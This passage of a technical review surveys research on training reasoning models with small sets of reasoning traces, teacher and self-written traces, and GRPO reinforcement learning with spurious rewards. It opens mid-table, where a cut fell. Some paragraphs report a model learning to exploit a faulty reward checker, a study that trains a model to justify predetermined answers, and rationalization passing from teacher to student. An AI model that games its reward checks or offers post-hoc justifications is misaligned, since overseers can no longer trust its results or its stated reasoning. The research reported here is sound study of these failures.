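|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

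The first two runs processed the same number of traces, counting repeats, but the one with an eighth as many different traces did much better. The AIME gap is only four questions out of 30, but the GPQA gap is about as large. Ren and colleagues conclude from the third run that more varied traces still help. They may be right, but the third run also processed eight times as many traces in total, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training.

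Kopiczko and colleagues, who found a similar result when comparing 1,600 and 51,200 traces, also tested sets as small as 200. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces written by Qwen3-8B. The model averaged 24.5% on AIME and GPQA after seeing 200 traces 32 times, and 10.6% after seeing 6,400 traces once. They used the learning rate that worked best for a single pass in every run, so this choice did not favor repetition.

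A large part of this gain comes from learning to finish responses. In the main experiment, which used a more general set of traces, the model trained for one pass finished 31% of its GPQA responses and scored 13% overall, while the model trained for 16 passes finished 99% and scored 40%. Accuracy on the finished responses was 43% and 41%. This comparison probably hides some real improvement, because a model that rarely finishes is likely to do so on the easier questions, and the model trained for 16 passes kept almost the same accuracy while also answering the harder ones.

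More traces do help when the number of passes stays the same. With 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 of the Qwen3-8B traces raised the average from 26% to 36%, though this also quadrupled the number of updates. Repetition gets more out of the traces a developer already has, but it would be a mistake to discard traces in order to repeat the rest more often.

It is unclear why memorizing a few hundred traces should help a model with new problems. Kopiczko and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining. The benefit of repetition does not seem to extend to pretraining. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found that repeating data during pretraining systematically damages models, and that an intermediate number of repeats does the most damage.

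### Smaller models can stay at the first stage

Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same 20,480 traces for eight passes. The 14-billion-parameter model improved the most. The 4B model also fell on MATH500, from 70.8% to 62.9%, and then rose to 86.2%, but its final responses averaged 7,600 tokens, compared with 5,300 for the 14B model.

The 1.7B model did not fully recover. Its MATH500 score fell from 58.9% to 42.9% after 40 updates and ended at 56.2%, with responses averaging 16,800 tokens, ten times their original length. On GPQA it ended at 9.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its responses there averaged 28,200 tokens, so most of them probably hit the limit before giving an answer. In one number-theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Its score on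 MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, did rise from 22% to 34%, so Ren and colleagues are too harsh in describing its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

To see what the larger model had learned better, the researchers gave the trained 14B and 1.7B models the same 11 long training traces and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. Among the words to which the 14B model assigned a much higher probability, "therefore" occurred 233 times, "alternatively" 91 times and "wait" 78 times. Both models can write these words, so the difference is in how well they predict where the words belong. This fits the distinction between form and placement, but the evidence is weak. The list ranks words by raw count, which favors common words, and the 14B model may have memorized more of its training data.

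Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of strength. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started far behind it on MATH500, at 53.7%, and reached only 80.3% after the same training. A very weak model may not dip at all. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.9% of MATH500 before training, so it had little room to fall, and it rose to 38.0% without a dip.

### Why 8,000 traces can hurt when 1,000 help

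Luo and colleagues found that training on 8,000 long traces made every model family they tested worse. Yet LIMO and s1, two models with 32 billion parameters, improved after training on about 1,000 traces or fewer. Model strength most likely explains the difference, since Luo and colleagues' largest model had only 14 billion parameters and their larger models recovered sooner.

The number of passes explains less than one might expect. LIMO's developers made 15 passes and s1's made five, but Luo and colleagues' 14B model processed 32,000 traces, counting repeats, in only four. Ren and colleagues' 14B model did well after processing about 20,000, also counting repeats, in the run with 2,500 different traces. The two models come from different generations, and the newer one may have been trained on much more step-by-step reasoning in pretraining.

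Luo and colleagues' instruction-tuned models also had more existing ability to lose than Kopiczko and colleagues' base models, but LIMO and s1 started from an instruction-tuned model too, so this difference can't explain their results. Some of the conflict may come from the length limit. Ren and colleagues' best model averaged 16,600 tokens per response on AIME, so Luo and colleagues' limit of 16,384 would have cut off many of its responses before the answer and made its score much lower. None of these groups varied model strength, starting checkpoint and number of training passes together, so how much each contributed is still a matter of judgment.

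### How long to train

Developers with large training sets usually make only a few passes over them. Olmo 3, for example, made two passes over more than two million examples. With 800 traces, two passes would probably end training too early. Eight is a more sensible starting point, with checkpoints saved along the way.

Kopiczko and colleagues recommend watching token accuracy, the share of tokens in a sample of the training traces for which the model's top guess is right. For Olmo3-7B it was 76% after one pass, 92% after eight and 98% after 16, and by then the benchmark scores had nearly stopped rising. The 4B model learned the traces faster, with a token accuracy of 96% after eight passes. Its average score peaked at 29% with eight passes and was only 12% in the run with 128. The number of updates was fixed, so the 128-pass run used only 400 different traces, compared with 6,400 in the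 eight-pass run. The lower score may therefore reflect the smaller set as well as too much repetition.

Rising loss on held-out traces, the usual sign of overfitting, is unreliable here. In the Olmo3-7B runs, that loss rose with the number of passes over the training data while benchmark scores improved.

Ren and colleagues also tried to overtrain their 14B model. Sixteen passes with the usual falling learning rate did no harm, and some scores continued to improve. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. Doubling that constant rate lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics, and responses began to grow longer again. For a strong model with about 20,000 traces, stopping too soon was a greater risk than overtraining. The margin between too little and too much training is narrower with a much smaller set or a weaker model.

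Results from an early checkpoint are most likely to be misleading while responses are still getting shorter or many of them fail to finish. They are especially unreliable for tasks outside the training domain. The 14B model exceeded its original MATH500 score within half a pass through the training data, but needed between two and four passes to exceed its original IFEval score. A developer who tested it after one pass would have concluded that learning mathematics had made it worse at following instructions.

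A bad score can also stay bad with more training. Over the last four passes, the 1.7B model's MATH500 responses shortened only from 17,100 tokens to 16,800, and its accuracy stayed at or slightly below its starting level. The learning rate was falling toward zero by then, which slows any change, but a few more passes are still unlikely to help a model in this state. Its developer would do better to try a stronger base model or different traces.

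## What is used in place of real traces, and what each substitute teaches

A developer without real traces often still has a set of problems with checked answers. Suppose a chemistry laboratory has 800 questions and the right answer to each, but no record of how anyone worked them out. It could have a stronger model or the student model itself attempt the questions, and keep the traces that end in the right answer. It could show a model each answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Or it could train on the questions and answers alone.

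### Traces from a stronger teacher

Most developers copy a stronger model, because it can solve problems that the student model can't and its traces may contain methods the student lacks. They normally discard traces with wrong final answers, but some bad reasoning still gets through. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to count the possible four-course programs drawn from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin that include English and at least one mathematics course. The model counted the three programs that contain both Algebra and Geometry, then counted the same three twice more under different descriptions. Its answer of 9 was correct by coincidence, because the six repeats equaled the number of programs it had missed, those with just one mathematics course.

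Chandra and colleagues also tested whether traces with wrong answers are worth keeping. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times, and randomly picked one right and one wrong attempt per problem where they could. They then trained small base models on the right attempts, the wrong attempts or human-written solutions. Some training sets were small, with 594 traces for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. For MBPP, the "wrong" programs compiled but failed at least one test. The table shows each small model's best accuracy during training.

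| Student and benchmark | Human solutions | Human solutions, reworded by the 27B model | 27B model's traces, wrong answers | 27B model's traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | – | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | – | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 17% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 30% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
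| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 45% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 46% | 45% | 47% |

Students scored higher after training on wrong traces than on correct human solutions in every row. On MATH500 the advantage is only two points, or ten questions, and the human solutions are a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B already scored 17% before training, with four worked examples in its prompt, and training on thousands of human solutions did not improve on that. The GSM8K gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 34% to 38% on it after training on right traces and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

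One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues offer is that model-written traces are closer to what the student would write anyway, so they are easier to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was about 0.57 on the larger model's traces and 0.86 on the human ones. The researchers also had the 27B model reword the human solutions, with instructions to add no new details, and this raised every score.

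The rewording test is less conclusive than it looks. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. That seems unlikely to explain a seven-point gain for Gemma-2-9B, and the 27B model may have made the steps clearer as well as more familiar. Length could also matter on GSM8K, where the human solutions are very short.

The other explanation is that traces with wrong answers are often mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten such traces from Gemma and found only minor mistakes in six, while four of ten traces with right answers had fundamental flaws. That sample is tiny, but a larger experiment also supports this explanation. The researchers had the 27B model write deliberately bad traces with made-up formulas, then mixed these with its traces that had right answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% on MATH500 before training. After training,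 it scored 23% with no bad traces in the mix, 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were.

The student's starting loss was nearly the same for all these mixtures, between 0.55 and 0.59. So the bad traces were about as close to its own way of writing as the others, but they still made it worse. Familiar traces are easier to learn, but the student also needs correct steps to learn from. When traces are scarce, a nearly correct trace from a capable model may be worth keeping for its correct steps.

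### When a new style hides an old ability

The strongest available teacher isn't always the best, and in some experiments this was true with as few as ten examples. One reason is that the student picks up the teacher's writing style along with its methods. Researchers isolated the harm from this in 2026 by training students on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, which contained almost no mathematics. They then tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

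Scores mostly held up on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the students answered with a single token. Some students did much worse on MATH500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning. The loss varied widely between pairs of models, but Qwen models lost accuracy even after training on answers from strong teachers such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The lost accuracy usually came back quickly when the researchers trained each weakened student on a small number of chat responses it had written before learning from the teacher. A few chat responses can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so most of the ability must still have been there. The student had lost the habits it normally relied on to use that ability.

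The researchers also gave a weakened Qwen model the opening of a solution by the original Qwen. The weakened model's accuracy rose much faster than that of Llama models given Qwen's openings. This suggests the openings did more than give away part of the solution, which should have helped the Llama models about as much. The researchers also trained a student to use its own style in one labeled mode and the teacher's style in another. The student did badly in mathematics only in the teacher's mode, although both modes used the same weights.

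A reasoning style includes the notation, the order of the steps and the points at which a model checks its work. Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, but they stopped after learning from a small Llama model. Their earlier training had taught them to reason in their own style, and they seem to reason poorly in an unfamiliar one. The single word "Okay", which raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 34 points, may help by returning the model to its familiar style.

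Style probably doesn't account for the whole loss. With 64 attempts per problem, a weakened student got closer to the original model's score but did not match it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly when the researchers trained all its weights. Some of the loss could also be temporary, like the early dip that Ren and colleagues found. Still, anyone whose student got worse after copying a teacher can run the same test with little compute, by training the student briefly on its own responses from before the copying. If the score returns, the new style had lowered it without removing the underlying ability.

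*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also favors outputs familiar to the model. It identifies training on a model's own outputs, with either RL or SFT, as the main reason gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. SFT on another model's outputs made the student's writing and internal representations drift considerably.

### Traces the student writes itself

The simplest way to keep a familiar style is to let the student write its own traces. The developer samples several attempts at each problem and keeps one that reaches the right answer. Training on these traces teaches the student to do reliably what it already does sometimes. But the method yields no traces for problems the student never solves, so the training set skews toward easier ones. RL builds on the same idea and can reduce the need for stored traces.

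In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used self-written traces mainly to make reasoning models less wordy. They had each model write new traces for 1,000 hard problems, then checked how much of each trace Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not write long traces, needed to reach the right answer. If Qwen needed none of the trace, they replaced it with a short note such as "Direct answer". If the beginning was enough, they kept only that, and if Qwen never succeeded, they kept the whole trace.

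In one comparison, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on AIME 2025 fell from 73.3% to 50.0% after training on its own traces, and to 43.3% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. On HMMT 2025, another high-school contest, it scored 53.3% with its own traces and 26.7% with DeepSeek-R1's. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap between the two sets of traces is two problems. The 53.3% is also hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' main results, in which the same method averaged 32.7% on HMMT over 16 attempts per problem.

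The main results are more reliable. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 59.3% before training, 56.4% after training on its own shortened traces and 51.4% after training on the public s1.1 set, whose traces come from DeepSeek-R1. R1's traces worked better than self-shortened ones for three students that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 51.6% to 57.2% with R1's traces and fell to 50.9% with its own shortened ones. These students already knew R1's style, which fits the idea that familiar traces teach better, but they were also weaker than R1 and had more to learn from it.

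Fan and colleagues, like Chandra and colleagues, found that traces with wrong answers could be worth keeping. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME, while training on only the 421 with right answers gave 43.3%. Filtering out the wrong answers removed many long traces on hard problems, which may have been the most useful. But it also cut the training set by more than half, and the scores again differ by only two problems.

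Wang's TraceForge combines a strong teacher's answers with the student's style. One Qwen model learns to reconstruct Qwen traces from a conversation and its answer, while a second model learns to tell the reconstructions from real traces. The two train against each other for five rounds. The first model can then take an answer from another company's model and write a Qwen-style trace that leads to it.

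Wang tested this with 5,000 coding examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, training one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the traces that came with the examples and another on Qwen-style traces for the same questions and answers. The copy trained on Qwen-style traces scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of Python problems with extra tests, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for the copy trained on Fable's. Fable's traces may be Anthropic's summaries rather than the real traces Wang takes them to be, and summaries would be easier to beat.

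Each result also comes from a single training run. The student that learned from Fable's traces scored 66% on HumanEval+, then fell to 34% and recovered to 65% as training continued. With swings that large, a final gap of six problems out of 164 means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

A familiar style was not enough by itself. Wang trained another student on the answers and traces of Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model from the same family. That student scored only 47% and 25%, and its responses increasingly fell into loops. TraceForge had also learned its style from Qwen3.8-Max's traces, so the quality of Fable's answers may have mattered as much as the style of the reasoning.

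### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

TraceForge generates its reasoning with access to the answer. Many developers do this more simply, by giving a model the question and the answer and asking for the steps between them. This can produce a trace for a problem that no available model can solve, and the trace nearly always ends in the right answer. But the trace can also contain steps that nobody could have found without knowing the answer.

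Someone asked to find two factors of 8,633 might divide by one small prime after another, or notice that 8,633 is 93² − 4², which gives (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97. Someone who has already seen the answer can write "89 looks like a promising divisor, and 8,633 ÷ 89 is 97". The division is correct and confirms the answer, but nothing in the question gives a reason to try 89.

A student that trains on this trace learns to write "89" after this question, which won't help with any other number. Across many such traces, it learns to name a candidate confidently and then confirm it. On a new problem it has no answer to work from, so the candidate will usually be wrong. The trace omits the failed divisions and the search for nearby squares, which could have taught the student how to find a factor.

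Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writing. For a question *Q*, an answer *A* and a trace of tokens *r*₁ to *r*_T, they compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

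Here *H* is entropy, which is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 1 bit when two are. If seeing the answer narrows eight equally likely tokens to two, that position adds 2 bits to the sum. In the factoring example, the difference would be large at "89" and close to zero through most of the division that follows. Another measure was how much easier the answer was to predict after seeing the finished trace.

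Peng and colleagues used both measures to sort traces. Only 38% of plain backward-written traces fell in the region they associate with genuine reasoning. They set the boundaries of that region themselves, so the figure is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute share. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the share fell slightly, to 37%, and the answer's influence on each token grew, perhaps because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. When the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then wrote the trace from the outline, the share rose to 55%.

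Students trained on backward-written traces did badly on contest mathematics. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 after training on plain traces for 100,000 chat questions. It fell only to 44.2% when the traces came from a version of the outline method that used a specially trained teacher. Peng and colleagues conclude that plain traces train students into a harmful style that is linear and confident, with no exploration.

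The fall in AIME scores can't be clearly attributed to backward-written traces, because the training questions contained no mathematics of comparable difficulty and the comparison did not include a student trained on the same questions with ordinary traces. Copying another model's chat answers can damage mathematical reasoning even without backward writing, so much of the fall may come from the student losing its earlier style. Peng and colleagues did compare the two kinds of trace on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, using 16,000 questions. Backward-written traces scored 44.0 and ordinary ones 45.2. There are good reasons to expect backward-written traces to do harm, but little clean evidence so far of how much.

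The method a model uses to write a trace backwards from an answer can matter a lot, though. Wang gave TraceForge and a rival method, TraceInversion, the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Students trained on TraceForge's traces scored 59% and 60% on the two coding benchmarks, while those trained on TraceInversion's scored 4% and 7%. Wang describes TraceInversion's traces as generic and says they often restate the answer instead of deriving it. It would help if someone without a stake in TraceForge repeated the comparison.

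Writing reasoning backwards from a known answer may be safer when it only has to explain one small step. If the page shows a search box and the expert clicked on it, there is little to invent. *WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use websites from recordings of expert actions, such as clicks and typing. Qwen3-8B wrote its own reason for each action, instead of using the reasons in the data. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 website tasks, its success rate was 16.4% before training, 16.5% after training on the original reasons and 18.2% after training on its own. When the researchers also selected the most useful steps from the recordings, the rates were 17.0% with the original reasons and 21.2% with the model's own. The model's own reasons did better in both comparisons, though only by a few tasks.

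Developers should also check that the answer is not left in the student's prompt during training. To create a model that justifies predetermined conclusions, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the correct answer and a request for plausible reasoning to each training question, and leaves the original traces unchanged. A carelessly built data pipeline could do the same by accident.

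A student can pick up the habit of justification from ordinary teacher traces too. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on responses from a model that favored gambles and sometimes rationalized its choices. The students began to rationalize as well. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so that a filter for rule-breaking answers would have removed nothing.

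### Answers with no trace

Training on answers alone avoids bad traces, but it can teach a reasoning model to stop writing traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each example had an explanation and a final answer, but the section where these models normally reason was empty. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing complete traces for chemistry questions altogether. Their chemistry scores kept rising, to between 50% and 57%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

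The damage was easier to see on GSM8K. In its default training format, Qwen3-8B ended up writing a complete trace for only 60% of the problems and solving 80% of them overall. It solved 98% of the problems for which it wrote a trace, which implies that it solved only about 53% of the others. The model could still do grade-school mathematics but often skipped the working. (Traces may have survived mainly on easier problems, which would exaggerate the difference.)

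The outcome depended partly on whether the training format put an empty trace section before the answer or left the section out. Llama-R1-8B lost all its chemistry traces when the examples had no trace section, but kept 71% when they had an empty one. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B did better without the section. The default format was the worse choice for three of the four models.

The simplest fix that Twist and colleagues tested is to exclude the empty reasoning section from the loss, so that training never rewards the model for writing nothing there. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept most of their traces on GSM8K and on coding problems, and many more of them in chemistry. Filling the empty sections with traces from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked even better for keeping traces in Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B. But it failed with Olmo-3-7B, which afterward completed its trace on only 22% of GSM8K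 problems. The other traces mostly broke off, even though the model usually had tokens left.

### Evidence from chemistry and finance

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics and code, where good traces are easy to find. In the chemistry experiment, adding a teacher's traces did not clearly improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B reached 55% at best with GPT-5-mini's traces and Nemotron-7B reached 49%, about the same as with explanations and answers alone. The test had only 256 questions, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. The explanations may also have partly served as traces, because they came before the final answer.

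Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, report a similar result in finance, where a model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one trained on a more advanced model's outputs. The evidence is weak because they published it on their company's website, alongside a finance model of their own. If the result holds up, some developers in specialist fields may not need a stronger teacher, because their model already has enough knowledge and lacks only practice with the kind of question.

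Specialist training can also reduce a model's general ability. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can greatly limit this loss. Lowering the learning rate is easier to try than collecting new traces.

### Choosing a substitute

A developer should usually begin with the student's own correct attempts, which are easy to produce and keep its style, and add a teacher's traces for problems that the student can't solve. Reasoning written backward from a known answer makes most sense for problems that no available model solves. If the laboratory with 800 chemistry questions starts from a model that already reasons, it should also train one copy on the answers alone, with the empty trace section left out of the loss. If a model trained on traces can't beat that copy, the traces are probably not worth producing.

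| Substitute | When to use it | Main risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own correct attempts | The student solves some of the problems | The set leaves out the hardest problems | Share of problems with at least one correct attempt |
| Traces from a stronger teacher | The teacher solves problems that the student can't | An unfamiliar style, or right answers from wrong steps | Whether brief training on the student's earlier responses restores lost accuracy |
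| Human solutions reworded by a model | Correct solutions exist but are terse or unlike the student's writing | The rewording adds mistakes | Whether each reworded step still follows |
| Reasoning written backwards from the answer | No available model solves the problem, or each step is small | Lucky guesses that the question does not support | Whether a reader who can't see the answer could have found each step |
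| Answers with no trace | There are no usable traces, or a cheap comparison is needed | The model stops writing traces | Share of responses with a complete trace, on new and old tasks |

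## What reinforcement learning adds after a small set of traces

The laboratory with 800 chemistry questions has no worked solutions, but it has the answers, and RL can train a model on those. Developers usually fine-tune the model on some traces first so that it already writes its reasoning and answer in the expected layout when RL begins. If this stage only has to teach the layout, superficial fine-tuning may be enough.

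### How group-based RL works

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1-Zero. GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same problem, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.6 and the other seven score −0.4 each. If seven are right, they score +0.4 each and the wrong one scores −2.6. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the strongest effect. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a needless "wait" in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

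Comparing attempts with one another saves memory, because no second model has to estimate how good each one is, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO also limits how far an update can move the model. Let *ρ* be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Training then maximizes, for each token of an attempt with score *A*,

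$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

When ε is 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a token in a good attempt stops improving the training objective once that probability has risen by 20%. Researchers call this limit clipping, and it is central to a dispute about random rewards described below.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing any success. If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 57%. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes waiting to update the model until enough attempts with nonzero scores have accumulated. This wastes fewer updates, but it can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

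A small set of traces can help RL by raising *p*, perhaps without teaching any reasoning. For example, a model that works out the right number but writes it in a place the checker does not parse has a *p* of zero, and a few examples of the correct layout could fix that.

The checker needs testing before anyone relies on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards. Rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, which is a concern for the chemistry laboratory. Accepting a wrong answer can be worse than rejecting a correct one if the model can learn to trigger the mistake. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced pass@1 to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

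### Eight wrong sums before RL

Misra and colleagues, whose small OLMo-2 model recovered from training on faulty GSM8K traces, tested 361 training sets. To make the errors realistic, they sorted 601 wrong traces from a trial RL run into six types, such as an arithmetic slip, an invented number or a forgotten step. A program then inserted one type of error into the first or last equation of a correct trace and carried the wrong value through the later steps. In some sets, the faulty examples had errors in both the trace and the answer, while in others only the trace or only the answer was wrong. The share of faulty examples ranged from 10% to 100%, and one set had no faults.

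After SFT, accuracy fell much more for some models than it did on average. One model solved almost no test problems before RL, but RL then brought every model to within two points of the one that started from clean traces.

Part of this recovery may have been easy. Traces with correct working but wrong final answers did more damage on average than traces that were wrong throughout. A model trained on the first kind may still do the working correctly and only have to stop giving wrong final answers.

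The researchers then made three-line examples with almost no content. Each asked for the sum of two random numbers, with the "reasoning" on one line and the answer on another. In the wrong version, the answer was random too, so an example might give 26 as the answer to 655 + 115. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with SFT, then trained it with RL on the full GSM8K training set. The scores below are pass@2.

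| Training before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The 69.30% is the best result from six sets of wrong sums, ranging from 8 to 256 examples. Correct addition should not lower a model's score by eight points, so the gap between the two sets of eight probably reflects chance differences between RL runs. But nearly all the other sets of sums also beat all 361 GSM8K sets, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

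Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model the form of reasoning, and RL then develops reasoning that works. They suggest that training on thousands of full solutions narrowed the range of approaches the model tried during RL. This fits the amount of training involved, since eight examples seen four times in batches of four produce only eight weight updates, compared with about 7,000 for the GSM8K traces. GSM8K's human-written solutions are also terse, and in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, small models learned less from them than from model-written traces. A model that has not learned to copy these solutions may be freer to develop reasoning steps that suit it.

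The model trained with RL alone scored low because its traces were poorly formatted and the test accepted an answer only if it came right after a "####" marker. Given 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1% of the test, and no other starting point beat that by as much as ten points. So the sums seem to have made the model much more reliable, mostly on problems it could already solve occasionally.

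Misra and colleagues also found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after RL. The GSM8K models all finished with such similar accuracy that there was little difference to predict, which weakens this evidence. Pass@2 also makes the scores look higher than most readers would expect. A model that solved each problem in 45% of its attempts would score about 70%.

On other tasks, RL does not always teach models to reason better. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two problems: choosing compatible activities for a schedule and finding the longest increasing subsequence. Scores improved, but often because RL had strengthened superficial shortcuts.

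### A poor start that RL did not repair

Luo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from long traces. They started with Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each size, they used one copy with no extra SFT, one fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces, and one fine-tuned on 128,000. They then trained every copy with GRPO on about 8,000 competition problems, with easier ones for the smallest model. The reward depended only on the final answer.

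RL raised the accuracy of the copies that started from 8,000 traces and shortened their responses, but throughout RL they stayed less accurate than the copies with no SFT and gave longer responses. The copies that started from 128,000 traces improved faster and finished well ahead. The smallest of these began RL behind the copy with no SFT and ended 13% ahead of it.

The starting models probably explain much of the disagreement with Misra and colleagues. OLMo-2 was a base model that had not learned the required layout, so even eight wrong sums helped by showing it that layout. Luo and colleagues' models already gave a clear final answer, so a small set of long traces taught them little about format that RL needed, and training on those traces damaged the way the models already worked.

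Long responses made the damage harder to repair. Misra and colleagues' model wrote only a few lines, and its limit of 512 tokens covered over 90% of its responses. Luo and colleagues stopped each practice attempt at 8,192 tokens, half the limit in their tests. This gave the model a reason to be brief, but an attempt that would have reached the right answer at 9,000 tokens scored zero, the same as a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi also describe penalties for cut-off responses as a source of noise in the reward.

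The number of SFT updates can't explain the difference, because the 8,000-trace run had about 4,000 updates, fewer than the faulty GSM8K runs that recovered fully. Its learning rate was two and a half times as high, however. The length of the RL stage might matter more. Misra and colleagues trained until scores stopped rising, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap for Luo and colleagues' models too.

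The success of training on 128,000 traces also limits how far the split between form and function applies. A model learns the layout long before the 128,000th example, so the later traces must have contributed something else, such as methods or more accurate checking. Misra and colleagues' benchmark, GSM8K, may have been too easy to require these. Its problems take a few steps of arithmetic that a base model can often do already, while competition problems require methods that a small model may not find in eight attempts.

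Developers short of traces can rarely collect 128,000, but they can train longer on the ones they have. Luo and colleagues made only four passes over the 8,000 traces, and models in other experiments got past the early dip by training on a small set for more passes. None of these experiments tested whether a model first trained on 8,000 traces repeated 16 times would still fall behind during RL, though the test would be useful and inexpensive.

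### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rising score during RL does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
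| The model's own most common answer before RL | 27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. A published method that trains a model on a single problem also worked on Qwen but gave most other models no gain. A developer with few problems should therefore be wary of any recipe tested only on Qwen.

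Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to something the model already did. Before RL, it wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and no more than 35% without. RL with random rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than 21 points, because that model lacked the skill of reasoning in code.

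Code can't fully explain the gains, because rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH500 score when the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing code. Rewarding a boxed answer no longer helped under that condition. They suggest that wrong answers are often close to right ones, and that the model learned to repeat itself less.

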